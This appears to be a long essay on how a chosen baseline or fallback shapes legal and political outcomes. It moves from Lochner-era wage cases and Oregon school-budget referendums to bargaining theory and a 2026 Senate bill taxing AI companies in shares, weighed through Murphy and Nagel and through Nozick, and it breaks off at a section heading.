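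Sunstein's claim fits *Adkins* much better than *Lochner*. In *Adkins*, Sutherland complained about making one person pay for another's needs. Peckham mostly argued in *Lochner* that bakers needed no protection, and his remark about labour laws, in context, concerns the bakers' competence more than anyone's wealth. The claim looks too broad as a description of how the Court decided cases for thirty years, and Bernstein has the stronger argument on this point.

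The third claim was that the Court abandoned *Lochner* because it realised that government inaction was not a neutral baseline. There is little support for this in *West Coast Hotel*. Most of the opinion is about precedent, the police power and respect for the legislature's judgment, and the passage about a subsidy comes near the end as an additional point.

*West Coast Hotel's Place in American Constitutional History* calls misleading the usual story that the justices gave way when President Franklin Roosevelt proposed to add members to the Court. The essay places the case in a dispute over whether the meaning of the Constitution can change with circumstances. Sutherland saw the case that way too, and insisted in his dissent, reproduced by the National Constitution Center, that economic events do not alter what the Constitution means.

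In his reply, *Lochnering* (2003), Sunstein conceded that *Lochner's Legacy* was "not a work of legal history" and called Bernstein's article extremely valuable. But he thought the article left out how the Court understood the police power, and he saw a close connection between that understanding and the common law.

*Adkins* supports him on this. Sutherland struck down the minimum wage partly because it did not protect people under a legal disability or prevent fraud. Legal disability and fraud are also grounds on which the common law will undo a contract. A chambermaid who accepts 25 cents an hour because she is poor has no such complaint, and Sutherland thought legislation could not give her one. So he seems to have used common-law ideas of a fair bargain to decide which problems a legislature could fix, whether or not he thought the common law was natural.

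Sunstein's reply also contains an error. He writes that, in the Court's view, the police power did not include maximum hours, but the Court upheld maximum-hours laws for miners in Utah and factory workers in Oregon.

Even if Bernstein is right about all three claims, the argument about baselines still holds, because it doesn't depend on what Peckham believed. Whether a minimum wage takes money from employers or stops them from shifting a cost to taxpayers depends on the starting point, and that starting point has to be defended. But Sunstein could no longer criticise modern judges for repeating a mistake the Court recognised and corrected in 1937. He would have to show in each new case that the baseline is a bad one.

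### Choosing another baseline

The $14.50 minimum is no more natural a baseline than the market wage. Under Washington's law, a conference of employers, workers and members of the public recommended the figure to a state commission. Other possible baselines are the wage Parrish could have got with equal bargaining power, or an equal share of the hotel's profits. If all of these are human choices, a judge who stops relying on the common law seems free to pick whichever baseline gives the result he wants.

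David Rivkin, a lawyer who had served in the Reagan and Bush administrations, suspected Sunstein of doing that. In *The Partial Constitution or the Sunstein Constitution?*, Rivkin observed that a complete rethinking of constitutional law had led Sunstein to familiar political conclusions. In Sunstein's view, government may not impair women's access to abortion, but it may ban most pornography and prohibit surrogacy. Rivkin thought one could defend any of these positions, but that holding all of them took "exceptional mental agility". He also feared that the approach would give federal judges vast new responsibilities.

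Bennett also noticed that Sunstein sometimes stretches "status quo" to cover widely held beliefs as well as property. For example, Sunstein says that courts treat obscenity law as neutral because it follows community standards, but treat laws against pornography as partisan because they rest on less popular ideas about sexual equality. If a baseline can be any common opinion that Sunstein rejects, calling it a baseline means only that he disagrees with it.

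Sunstein answers that a baseline must be justified by reasons that appeal to the public good, not only to someone's private interest. Under this requirement, the hotel could not defend 25 cents an hour merely by saying that it was the going rate or that higher wages would reduce its profits, and Parrish could not win simply by saying that she would like more money.

But both sides still have good reasons. The hotel could argue that some women would lose their jobs if the minimum were higher, and that an employer who did not make a worker poor has no special duty to support her. Parrish could argue that she had no real bargaining power, and that the public would have to pay what the hotel saved. All of these reasons are public-spirited, so the requirement to give reasons doesn't settle the dispute. It mainly ensures that people argue about jobs, bargaining power and responsibility instead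 of about who is interfering with whom.

A second answer for judges is to leave the choice to someone else. *The First Amendment's Real Lochner Problem* (Lakier 2020) describes a view on which the Court's error in 1905 was to second-guess the economic policy of an elected legislature. On that view, Peckham could believe in the market wage as long as he did not impose it on New York. Hughes did not impose his own baseline on the states. He allowed Washington to have a minimum wage but did not require one in states that had chosen not to have it. *Lochner and Constitutional Continuity* (Bernstein 2011) notes that the Court no longer seriously reviews economic regulation under the due process clause.

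Deference works well for wages, because the Constitution does not mention them, but less well where the Constitution requires judges to protect something. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when government takes private property, and a judge must decide what the owner had before deciding whether government has taken any of it. Sunstein would keep existing holdings as the baseline there, partly because people have planned around them. That would not satisfy Rivkin, who could fairly ask why people's plans matter so much more when government takes land than when it changes the price of labour.

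Requiring reasons also does not help when the people who must weigh them cannot agree. If half a legislature prefers Sutherland's reasons and half prefers Hughes's, no bill passes, and in a state with no minimum wage the chambermaid keeps earning 25 cents an hour.

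## Oregon school budgets: how the fallback shapes the bargain

When a legislature deadlocks over a minimum wage, the existing rules stay in force. Sometimes, however, the law attaches quite a different consequence to a failure to agree. In Oregon, until 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its budget could not simply carry on with last year's. It had to fall back on an amount that state law tied to the district's spending in 1916. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, give the rule in slightly simplified form:

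- amount a district may spend without a vote = base × 1.06^(years since 1916)

A district with a base of $20,000 could therefore spend about $493,000 in 1971 without voter approval, while a district with a base of zero could spend nothing without it. Education Week (1989) reported that 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no tax base and had to ask voters for money every year. In several instances, schools had closed because voters refused. The fallback in those districts was not the status quo in the everyday sense, since a school that was open in May could be closed in the autumn.

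### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a school board proposes a budget and voters accept it or get the fallback. The board wants the largest budget that at least half the voters will approve. Its motive need not be selfish, because a superintendent may believe that the town needs better schools. Each voter has an ideal budget and likes a proposal less the further it is from that ideal.

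Suppose the median voter wants a budget of 100 and dislikes deviations equally in both directions. If the fallback is 60, rejecting the board's proposal leaves her 40 short of her ideal. She will therefore accept anything up to 140, which is 40 too much. Everyone who wants more than 100 will accept 140 too, so it passes. With a fallback of 90, the board can get only 110. As long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, the most the board can win is:

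- largest budget that passes = 2 × median voter's ideal − fallback

With a fallback of zero, the board can get a budget of 200. If the fallback is 100 or more, no budget larger than the fallback can pass, so the board does best to spend the fallback.

The board therefore gains from a fallback that it would hate to see take effect. A majority would choose 100 over 140 if both were on the ballot, but only the board decides which options appear there.

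In the 1970s Congress considered a bill that would have made federal programmes seek fresh authority at least every five years and justify their budgets from zero. Romer and Rosenthal argued that such a rule could work against people who wanted to restrain the government. If a majority was unwilling to let a programme lapse, and busy committees stopped drafting their own alternatives, the threat of a zero budget would help the agency get more money.

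### The evidence from the referendums

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, tested the model on 111 Oregon districts that held budget elections in 1971. They estimated how each board's proposed spending per student depended on family income, the cost to a household of each extra dollar per student, the number of students per family and the fallback. They also estimated the threshold below which a district could not run its schools at $211 per student, compared with an average proposal of $957.

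Boards just below the threshold proposed 14.3% more than boards just above it. The standard error is large, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 25%, but the direction is what the model predicts. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, add that Oregon districts that held no referendum spent over 99% of what the law allowed without one. Portland, which had a very high fallback, was usually one of these districts.

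Above the threshold, the results fit the simple formula less well. It predicts that budgets fall steadily as the fallback rises, but proposals were about 1.8% higher when the fallback was 10% higher. On these estimates, a district with a fallback of roughly twice the threshold would propose as much as one whose schools might close. Ladha and colleagues note that the theory makes no clear prediction here once turnout is uncertain. The data therefore support the claim that a threat of closure raises budgets, but not the formula's exact predictions.

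Voters also seem to have misjudged the threat, behaving almost as if state aid, which averaged $229 per student, did not exist. If they had counted it, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, later modelled a situation where only the proposer knows the fallback for certain and the proposal may give voters a clue about what the fallback is.

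Delay seems to have helped the boards. Districts could try again after voters rejected a budget, and 42 of the 111 had to. Only 10 of them cut their budget by more than 2% for the second vote, while 16 left it unchanged and three asked for more. All 42 eventually passed a budget, four of them on the fourth attempt. In some districts the number of No votes fell even though turnout rose substantially. Ladha and colleagues suggest that some opponents changed their minds as closure approached. They also cite a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget, then passed the same one after more women with school-age children turned out.

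Stevens and Mason reached a similar conclusion about Oregon's referendums from 1981 to 1986. In *Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (1996), they found that large districts used inadequate tax bases and implicit threats of closure to get more spending than the median voter wanted.

School boards in New York had a weaker threat than those in Oregon. If New York voters rejected a budget, the district could adopt a "contingency" budget that kept the schools open, though it might have to drop activities such as interscholastic sports. Romer and colleagues examined 544 New York districts in 1975–76, of which 142 lost their first vote. In large districts the Yes vote averaged close to 50%, as one would expect if boards asked for as much as voters would accept. Small districts tended to pass their budgets by overwhelming margins, so their boards were probably asking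 for something closer to what the median voter wanted.

### Oregon's voters change the fallback

In May 1987, 55.5% of Oregon voters approved a fallback, called a "safety net", that let a school district keep levying as much as it had the year before, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987) reported that 19 districts resorted to the safety net that autumn after a run of defeats at the polls in August, and another 18 followed in September.

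*The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) compared budgets before and after Oregon introduced the safety net in 1987. It found that the safety net sharply limited the boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening closure. This is better evidence than a comparison between districts, which may differ in unmeasured ways, although other things may also have changed in Oregon that year.

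Two years later the legislature proposed going further by giving the 100 districts without a tax base a permanent one, which could grow by up to 6% a year without a vote. This time 58.9% of voters said no, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*. The model suggests one possible reason, though voters may have had others. A fallback that grows by 6% a year can overtake the budget the median voter wants, and after that the board no longer needs her approval.

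The safety net had the opposite problem because it froze the levy in dollars. At 4% inflation, a frozen levy buys about 18% less after five years. The longer a district stayed on it, the more its voters would have stood to lose by rejecting the next budget.

### When more people have to agree

Suppose a district has five voters, whose ideal budgets are 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140. The largest budget the board can pass depends on both the fallback and the number of votes it needs:

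| Fallback | Three of five must agree | Four of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 140 | 100 | 60 |
| 0 | 200 | 160 | 120 |

With a fallback of 60, a unanimity rule lets the voter who wants 60 block any increase, even though the other four want one. She has no reason to bargain, because she gets what she wants if the talks fail. Samuels feared this kind of holding out under Buchanan's unanimity rule. The four-fifths rule happens to produce 100, the median voter's ideal, because the extra vote the board needs offsets its control of the ballot. So a supermajority rule can sometimes correct an imbalance.

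If the fallback is zero, nobody is content with it. Even if approval must be unanimous, the board can get a budget of 120, twice what the thriftiest voter wants. Supermajority rules give more power to people who like the fallback, who are not always the people who want to spend least.

Romer and colleagues used their New York estimates to simulate supermajority rules. In the simulation, raising the requirement from a simple majority to 60% cut average spending by about 5%, and raising it to two-thirds cut spending by about 9%. In the district with the largest effect, the cuts were 17% and 28%. The researchers treat these figures as a first approximation because they assumed that boards would simply aim for more votes and that voters would not change their behaviour.

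### Voting without knowing who will gain

Voters may also reject a change that most of them would welcome once they had it. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) illustrates this with a two-industry economy. Here is the example in dollars, with 100 workers.

Forty people work in an industry that will benefit from freer trade, and each knows that she will gain $200. The other 60 work in an industry that will suffer. Twenty of them will do well out of the change and gain $200 each, while 40 will lose $200 each, but none of the 60 knows which group he will be in. The reform would leave 60 people better off and 40 worse off, and raise total income by $4,000. Yet each of the 60 uncertain workers expects to lose:

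- (20 × $200 − 40 × $200) ÷ 60 = −$67

All 60 vote no, and the reform fails. Nobody has made a mistake, and nobody is especially afraid of risk.

Fernandez and Rodrik think this helps explain the history of trade reform in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey. Authoritarian governments there opened their economies against the wishes of businesses, which later became the reforms' firmest defenders. In a democracy, a promise to compensate the losers might win the vote, but the winners would be a majority afterwards and could break it.

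Uncertainty can also get a bad reform passed. Suppose only ten of 100 voters are sure to gain. Of the other 90, 20 will gain $300 each and 70 will lose $67 each, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each expects to gain about $15 on average, so everyone votes yes and 70 people regret it. Those 70 now know that the reform hurts them, and they are a majority, so they can repeal it. When voters reject a reform, they don't learn who would have gained, so they have no new reason to change their minds. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty tends to favour the status quo.

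*Resistance to Reform* (Ciccone 2001), a reply with the same main title as the original paper, disputes this. If all 100 workers in the first example were equally unsure of their prospects, each would expect to gain $40 and the reform would pass unanimously. In this simpler case, uncertainty blocks only changes that reduce total income. Ciccone also points out that once a reform is in force, people move into the industries that benefit and then vote to keep it, including some who would have opposed it if they had known their own prospects. The original result is a valid example of what can happen, but it depends on some people already knowing that they will gain, because the others leave those gains out of their own calculations.

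### Two parties and a moving fallback

In many disputes, two parties must agree on a division without a vote. The standard formula for these cases comes from the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash looked for a rule that wastes nothing, treats identical bargainers identically, does not depend on the units in which each measures gains, and gives the same result if someone removes an option the parties would not have chosen. The only rule that meets all four conditions picks the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks.

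Suppose two parties with equal bargaining power are dividing 100, and each values every unit equally. If they fail to agree, the first gets 40 and the second gets 10. Agreement therefore adds 50, and the product of their gains is largest when each takes 25 of it. The first party ends up with 65 and the second with 35.

Now suppose they put off the decision, and in the meantime the first party's fallback rises to 60. Agreement adds only 30, each takes 15 of it, and the split becomes 75 to 25. The first party has gained 10 without making a better argument or a threat. In general:

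- first party's share = (total + its own fallback − the other's fallback) ÷ 2

The first party can do well by waiting even if the delay also shrinks the total. If the total falls from 100 to 80, the first party still gets 65, as it would have at the start, while the second party gets 15 instead of 35 and so bears the entire loss. A fortune that grows during a long delay can raise its owner's fallback.

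Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls the fallback the "status quo", as do Romer and Rosenthal. The term can mislead, because a party may do very well today and still have a poor fallback. The party with more money also does not always have the better fallback.

Suppose a rich developer wants to buy a retired teacher's house, and the purchase would create $500,000 of value for them to share. The developer could instead make $300,000 from a smaller project that does not need the house, but the permit for that project expires in June. The teacher is happy to stay where she is. If they settle in May, the formula gives her $100,000 on top of what the house is worth to her. If they settle in July, when the developer no longer has the other project, she gets $250,000 above that value.

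## The 2026 bill to tax AI companies in shares

If Congress never agrees on a new tax for AI companies, the existing tax code still applies, and shareholders keep most of whatever the companies become worth. On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate. The bill would instead require each large AI company to give half its stock to a public fund.

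### How the levy would work

The bill covers any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training used at least 10^25 computing operations. "Computing infrastructure" includes semiconductors for AI data centres, so a chip designer such as Nvidia would apparently owe the tax along with OpenAI and Anthropic. The tax has no sliding scale, so a company with $201 million in these receipts would owe half its stock, while one with $199 million would owe nothing.

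The company would pay in newly issued shares. Suppose it has one billion shares worth $100 each and gives the Treasury another billion. The company is still worth $100 billion, but each share is now worth $50. Legally the company pays the tax, but the cost falls on whoever holds its shares that day, whether a founder or a pension fund.

A company that later issued more stock, even to pay employees, would have to give the fund an equal number of new shares, although Sanders calls this a one-time tax. Suppose that after the levy a company worth $100 billion raises $20 billion from new investors to build a data centre that is worth what it cost. The company is now worth $120 billion. The new investors need a sixth of it to hold shares worth the $20 billion they put in, and the fund keeps its half. That leaves a third, or $40 billion, for the other private shareholders, who had $50 billion before.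 They would break even only if the data centre were worth twice its cost. The company could avoid this loss by borrowing the money or using past profits.

A company that combines AI with other kinds of business would have to separate the two within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The AI company could not own a stake in any other kind of business, belong to one, or share directors with one. It would owe the tax on the day of the split or at the 90-day deadline, whichever came first, so it would gain nothing by delaying the split.

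A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. No more than four members could belong to one party. The president would nominate them, subject to Senate confirmation, from lists drawn up by the leader of the majority in each chamber (the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House). For two of the seven seats, these leaders would not have to consult the other party, although the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders describes the lists as bipartisan in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

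The commission would also choose as many directors of each company as its shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even if that reduced profits. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but half the votes might not be enough. A tie would block anything that needs a vote, such as a merger, but managers could still do what they already have authority to do.

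Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. Congress could spend 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion, enough to pay everyone in the country about $1,000. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders expects the cash to come from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Since the fund would receive only half of any dividend, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total to cover this spending.

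The senator's office also claims that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but a fall in their price would still shrink the fund and the annual payments.

Republicans control Congress, and the bill has made little progress. In mid-August, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still showed only one sponsor and no action since June, when the Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

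### Other ways to give the public a share

The idea of collecting the tax in stock came from two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose *Sharing the Algorithm* proposed that companies developing generative AI make a single tax payment in equity. Harpaz (2025) explains in *SSRN Review & Roundup* that they meant it as a response to several harms, including disruption to work and extreme concentrations of wealth. Polcz and Bearer-Friend write in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026) that Sanders took up their framework and that public co-ownership of AI now has bipartisan support.

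The bill has only one sponsor, but the general idea has support elsewhere. President Donald Trump has talked about giving the public "pieces" of AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. The White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one.

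OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" earlier in 2026 in its plan *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in economic growth from AI. Sanders cites the plan as support for the bill, but a company can favour a public stake in growth without favouring the transfer of half its own stock. As Roll Call reported, Sanders wants to go further than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by giving the public the power to refuse harmful developments.

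Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more conditional suggestion that June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He thinks that if AI permanently reduces the demand for human labour, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. Governments could pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax, and could also set up universal capital accounts.

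Waiting to see whether the jobs disappear is reasonable if they might not. An opinion piece against AI-specific taxes (Fortune, 2026) points out that workers' and capital owners' shares of national income stayed roughly stable through a century of labour-saving inventions. But Amodei also warns that the economy could get stuck with very fast growth and very high inequality. If that happens, the evidence that would justify the tax may arrive when the people who would pay it are hardest to tax.

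Senator Elizabeth Warren would instead tax the energy that data centres use. In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, Warren (2026) combines this with higher taxes on the wealthy and corporations generally. The energy tax would raise money every year, and companies could reduce it by using less electricity, but it would give the public no shares or votes.

In an older, voluntary proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggested that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The threshold might be 1% of the world's annual output, then about $850 billion. They thought companies might sign because the promise would cost little while such profits were unlikely. A company with a one-in-a-thousand chance of owing $100 billion faces an expected cost of $100 million. Once the profits are certain, the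 same promise costs the full $100 billion, so a company that hasn't yet signed has little reason to do so.

### Half of what the owners have

In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), the philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argue that people should not judge a tax by how much the government takes of what they had, though doing so seems natural. By that measure, Sanders's levy would take half of what an owner with $2 billion of AI stock had, leaving her with $1 billion. Murphy and Nagel were writing about taxes in general, and mostly about income.

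People earn their incomes in a modern market, which depends on property law, contracts, courts, police and a currency. Government has to provide these and needs taxes to pay for them. Without taxes there would be no such market, so pretax income is not what people would earn in a world without taxes. Nobody can therefore have a right to keep all of it, and it cannot be the baseline for measuring what government takes. Murphy and Nagel call the opposite assumption "everyday libertarianism", because many people who reject libertarian politics still think of their gross pay as entirely theirs.

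Murphy and Nagel would ask which system of property, taxes and public spending is the most just as a whole. Hale had already argued that property law shapes what people earn. Murphy and Nagel add that tax law helps to define property, so an injustice in taxation has to be an injustice in the whole system. In their view, neither the state nor the citizen owns anything until the law settles who owns what.

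AI stock suits this argument well because corporate law creates shares and protects their owners from the company's creditors if it fails. A shareholder therefore cannot say that she would have had $2 billion if the government had left her alone. She can truthfully say that she had $2 billion under last week's law and has $1 billion under this week's, but she needs a further argument to show that the change is unjust.

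Even people who favour the tax sometimes assume the baseline that Murphy and Nagel reject. In an interview for Stanford Law School's *The Case for a Public Share in AI*, Bearer-Friend describes tax as how "we use the law to share what we have". Murphy and Nagel would reply that the law, including tax law, determines what we have in the first place.

Their argument has a gap, however. Suppose the courts, police and other institutions that a market needs cost 10% of national income. Nobody can then keep all of their pretax income, but owners might still claim the other 90%. Sanders's levy would pay for cheques to the public, not for the courts, and AI companies became worth trillions of dollars without it.

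Murphy and Nagel can answer that the owner got rich in a market that had public universities, government research and a central bank as well as courts and police, and nobody knows what she would have earned with only courts and police. To claim the 90%, she has to explain why a minimal state is the right comparison. This is a good answer, but it doesn't support a public share of either 10% or 50%, so anyone who claims half the stock for the public has to defend that figure too.

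### Objections to applying the argument to the levy

People in the tradition of John Locke hold that people can have a moral right to property before any law exists. If a woman alone on an island builds a canoe, a newcomer who takes it wrongs her even if no law forbids it. Murphy and Nagel accept that individual freedom may require some private property, but they deny that this gives anyone a right to whatever the market pays before tax. One person made the canoe from wood that nobody owned, while an AI company relies on thousands of employees, many investors and training data that, as Sanders complains, it often took without paying. A right to what one makes therefore doesn't determine how much of the company belongs to a person who bought shares in it.

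Rights that come entirely from convention can still be binding. A lease exists only because of law, yet a landlord who changes the locks wrongs the tenant. Murphy and Nagel can agree with this. Under a just system, people are entitled to what the rules leave them, and officials may not simply take more. But this does not entitle people to rules that never change.

American courts would face the narrower question of whether the levy is a tax or a taking, because the Fifth Amendment's rule on compensation does not cover taxes. Sanders's bill calls the levy an excise tax. If a court treated it as a taking instead, the government would have to pay for the shares, which would defeat the bill's purpose. Murphy and Nagel's argument is about justice and would not settle this legal question.

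Their argument also fits a standing tax better than a sudden levy. Someone who takes a job knowing the income tax rate has never had a legal claim to the whole salary. But someone who holds AI stock acquired it under rules that let her keep all of it, and the levy would apply to stock she already owns.

Economists have long found a sudden levy on existing capital attractive, because it can't discourage investment that has already been made. This works only if investors believe the government won't do it again. Under Sanders's bill they would know to expect another levy, because any new company would owe half its stock once its AI receipts passed $200 million. Suppose a start-up needs $700 million and has a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $10 billion, but will otherwise be worthless. Its backers can expect $1 billion on average, so the investment is worthwhile. With the levy they can expect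 only $500 million, so a sensible investor would refuse.

Murphy and Nagel have no reason to reject this objection, since they want people to judge taxes by their effects, including effects on incentives. It is also better than the complaint about taking half, because it would be just as strong if nobody had a prior claim to the money. Its strength depends on how many useful companies the tax would stop from starting, and on whether slower investment in AI would be bad. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy group, warns that giving the government power in the boardroom would slow innovation, while Sanders wants the public to have that power.

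Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in comments in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the government cannot stay neutral if it owns part of the AI companies it buys from, taxes and investigates. Owning half the stock would give the federal government a much larger interest in their success than it already has from collecting 21% of corporate profits. A safety rule that cut the companies' value by $1 trillion would cost the fund $500 billion, and voters might see their annual payments fall.

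The levy could be less hostile to the companies than it looks. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that a public fund may end up protecting them from regulation and competition. If so, the incumbents would be giving up shares in return for that protection. Sanders's bill forbids the fund to rescue failing AI companies, but it could not stop Congress from considering the fund when it writes safety rules.

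DeHaven also rejects Sanders's comparison with Alaska and Norway, whose funds hold revenue from resources that their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that AI is also built on a public resource, humanity's accumulated knowledge. They disagree about who owned what at the start, and that baseline determines whether the levy looks like rent or confiscation.

### When the founder sells first

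Suppose Congress debates the levy for three years. In that time, a founder who owns 100 million of the company's one billion shares sells them all at $100 each, for $10 billion. Congress then unexpectedly passes the levy, and the company issues another billion shares to the fund. The share price falls to $50, so the people who bought the founder's shares lose $5 billion, while the founder loses nothing.

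Delay doesn't reduce the fund's stake, since it gets half the company whoever owns the rest. If the company doubled in value during the three years, the fund's half would double too. The public loses three years of payments and votes, but delay mainly benefits the founder at the expense of the buyers, who paid full price.

The founder escapes completely only if the levy comes as a surprise. If buyers think there is one chance in five that Congress will pass it, they will pay about:

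- price = $100 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = $90

The founder then gets $9 billion, losing $1 billion to a levy that may never happen. The buyers lose $4 billion if the levy happens and gain $1 billion if Congress drops the idea. A serious threat of a levy therefore reduces what founders get even if they sell early, but a bill with one sponsor is a weak threat.

The economist Gordon Tullock described the same mechanism in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), using taxi licences as an example. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, so fares rise and the first licence holders make extra money. They then sell their licences for $200,000 each. Passengers still pay too much, but the new owners earn only an ordinary return after paying for the licence. If the city abolishes the limit, the new owners lose $200,000 each, while the first holders keep their gains.

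AI stock differs from a taxi licence because the government did not create AI companies' profits by limiting the number of companies. Tullock was also concerned with privileges that make society poorer, and low taxes on AI companies may not do that. But in both cases buyers pay a price based on the expectation that the present rules will continue, and the first owner takes the gain when she sells. Each sale then makes reform harder to defend. Someone convinced that the founder did not deserve the $10 billion may still hesitate to take $5 billion from a teachers' pension fund that bought the shares in good faith, although it is debatable how much weight the fund's expectations deserve.

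Delay also increases the number of people who would oppose the levy. Bearer-Friend and Polcz note in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that OpenAI and Anthropic announced plans to sell shares to the public in the fall of 2026, at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Founders, employees and large investors own most of a company's shares before such a sale, but afterwards millions of people may own a few through retirement accounts. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders cites the hundreds of billions of dollars in company stock that state pension funds already hold as a precedent for public ownership, but the levy would halve the value of any AI shares in those funds.

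Other taxes would reach different people once the founder has sold:

| Measure | When it collects | Who pays after the founder has sold |
|---|---|---|
| Levy in shares | When the law takes effect, and on later share issues | The buyers |
| Higher capital gains tax | When an owner sells at a profit | Later sellers, if the rate rises after the founder's sale |
| Tax on data-centre energy | As the company uses energy | Current owners, and perhaps customers |
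| Windfall Clause | When profits pass the threshold | Current owners |

A founder who sells shares after the capital gains rate goes up pays the higher rate. At today's top federal rate of 23.8%, someone who sold $10 billion of shares that had cost her almost nothing would owe about $2.4 billion, and at 40% she would owe $4 billion. But according to ITEP, a tax research institute, the tax code does not count a rise in the value of shares as income until the owner sells them. A founder can avoid the capital gains tax for years by keeping her stock, but the levy would still take half of that stock.

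Congress could also charge everyone who held AI stock on the day Sanders introduced the bill, whether or not they sold it later, and give an allowance to those who sold at a lower price because of the bill. The founder in the example would then owe $5 billion, and the buyers would owe nothing. The bill contains no such rule, and the 90 days between its enactment and the levy would give shareholders another chance to sell.

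## Whether the owners of AI companies are entitled to their shares

A founder who sells $10 billion of AI stock while Congress debates a levy has either escaped a fair tax or kept what was already hers. Murphy and Nagel would say that her claim to the money depends on whether the legal system as a whole is just. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends the best-known alternative, which is that people's right to what they own depends on how they acquired it, whatever the tax code says.

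### How a holding becomes just

Nozick's entitlement theory has three principles. The first covers acquiring things that nobody owns, the second covers transferring them by sale, gift or inheritance, and the third, rectification, covers correcting violations of the first two. People are entitled to whatever they hold in line with these principles, regardless of how much they have or how hard they worked for it.

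Nozick's main example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. The example starts with whatever distribution of money you think is fair, perhaps equal shares. Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his home games. A million people come during the season, so he gets $250,000, far more than anyone else has. The fans were entitled to their quarters and chose to spend them on watching him, and people who stayed at home still have what they had before. Nozick asks how the new distribution can be unfair if the old one was fair. To keep shares equal, the government would have to stop people from paying Chamberlain or repeatedly take the money back.

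An AI company can make the same argument on a larger scale. If 50 million people each pay $20 a month for a chatbot, the company takes in $12 billion a year, all of it from willing customers. But customers who agreed to buy a chatbot did not also agree, on behalf of people who never subscribed, to whatever political influence the owners can buy with the proceeds.

Nozick's example also doesn't show that Chamberlain deserves the money. Philosophers use "justice" to mean several things, including fairness between people, and *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* points out that Nozick never explains the concept. His argument is mostly about what others may take from an owner by force. Someone could accept it and still think that AI founders are paid far more than they deserve.

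The theory also does not protect holdings merely because they exist. Buchanan started from present rights because they are in force, but Nozick's argument works only if the fans acquired their quarters justly. If a fan stole his quarter, Chamberlain has no right to keep it. On this view, delay by itself does not change who is entitled to what, although Waldron argues that changed circumstances can sometimes make a bad title good. When Congress postpones a levy, a founder therefore gains improperly only if the founder's title is bad, because the founder then goes on holding other people's property.

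### Wages, investments and public money

The most recent transactions in AI stock look a lot like the ticket sales. Investors paid cash for shares, and engineers accepted stock as part of their pay. Hale would say each bargain depended on what the parties could withhold from each other. Nozick would accept that, but he counts a choice as voluntary if the people who limited someone's options were acting within their rights.

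Contracts can therefore pass on a good title but cannot create one. If an investor bought $1 million of shares with money from a fraud, the victims may have a better claim to the shares than the investor does. Few people could trace their savings very far back, and a large AI company has raised money from many investors.

AI companies also use methods that university researchers developed partly with government grants. Nozick thought that taxing earnings was on a par with forced labour, so he would presumably say that the government wronged the taxpayers who funded those grants. But a company that later read the published papers took nothing from those taxpayers. People who think the taxes were legitimate can reach much the same conclusion, because the government let anyone use the results without asking for shares in return, though it could have made shares a condition of use.

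Subsidies are a harder case for the companies. If one state gives a data centre a $100 million grant and another excuses it from $100 million in tax, Nozick would regard the grant as other people's money and the exemption as letting the company keep its own. Murphy and Nagel would treat the two alike, because each leaves the company $100 million better off than the general rules would. But even on Nozick's view, an owner who calls Sanders's levy confiscation should be willing to return the grant.

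### The water hole and the new drug

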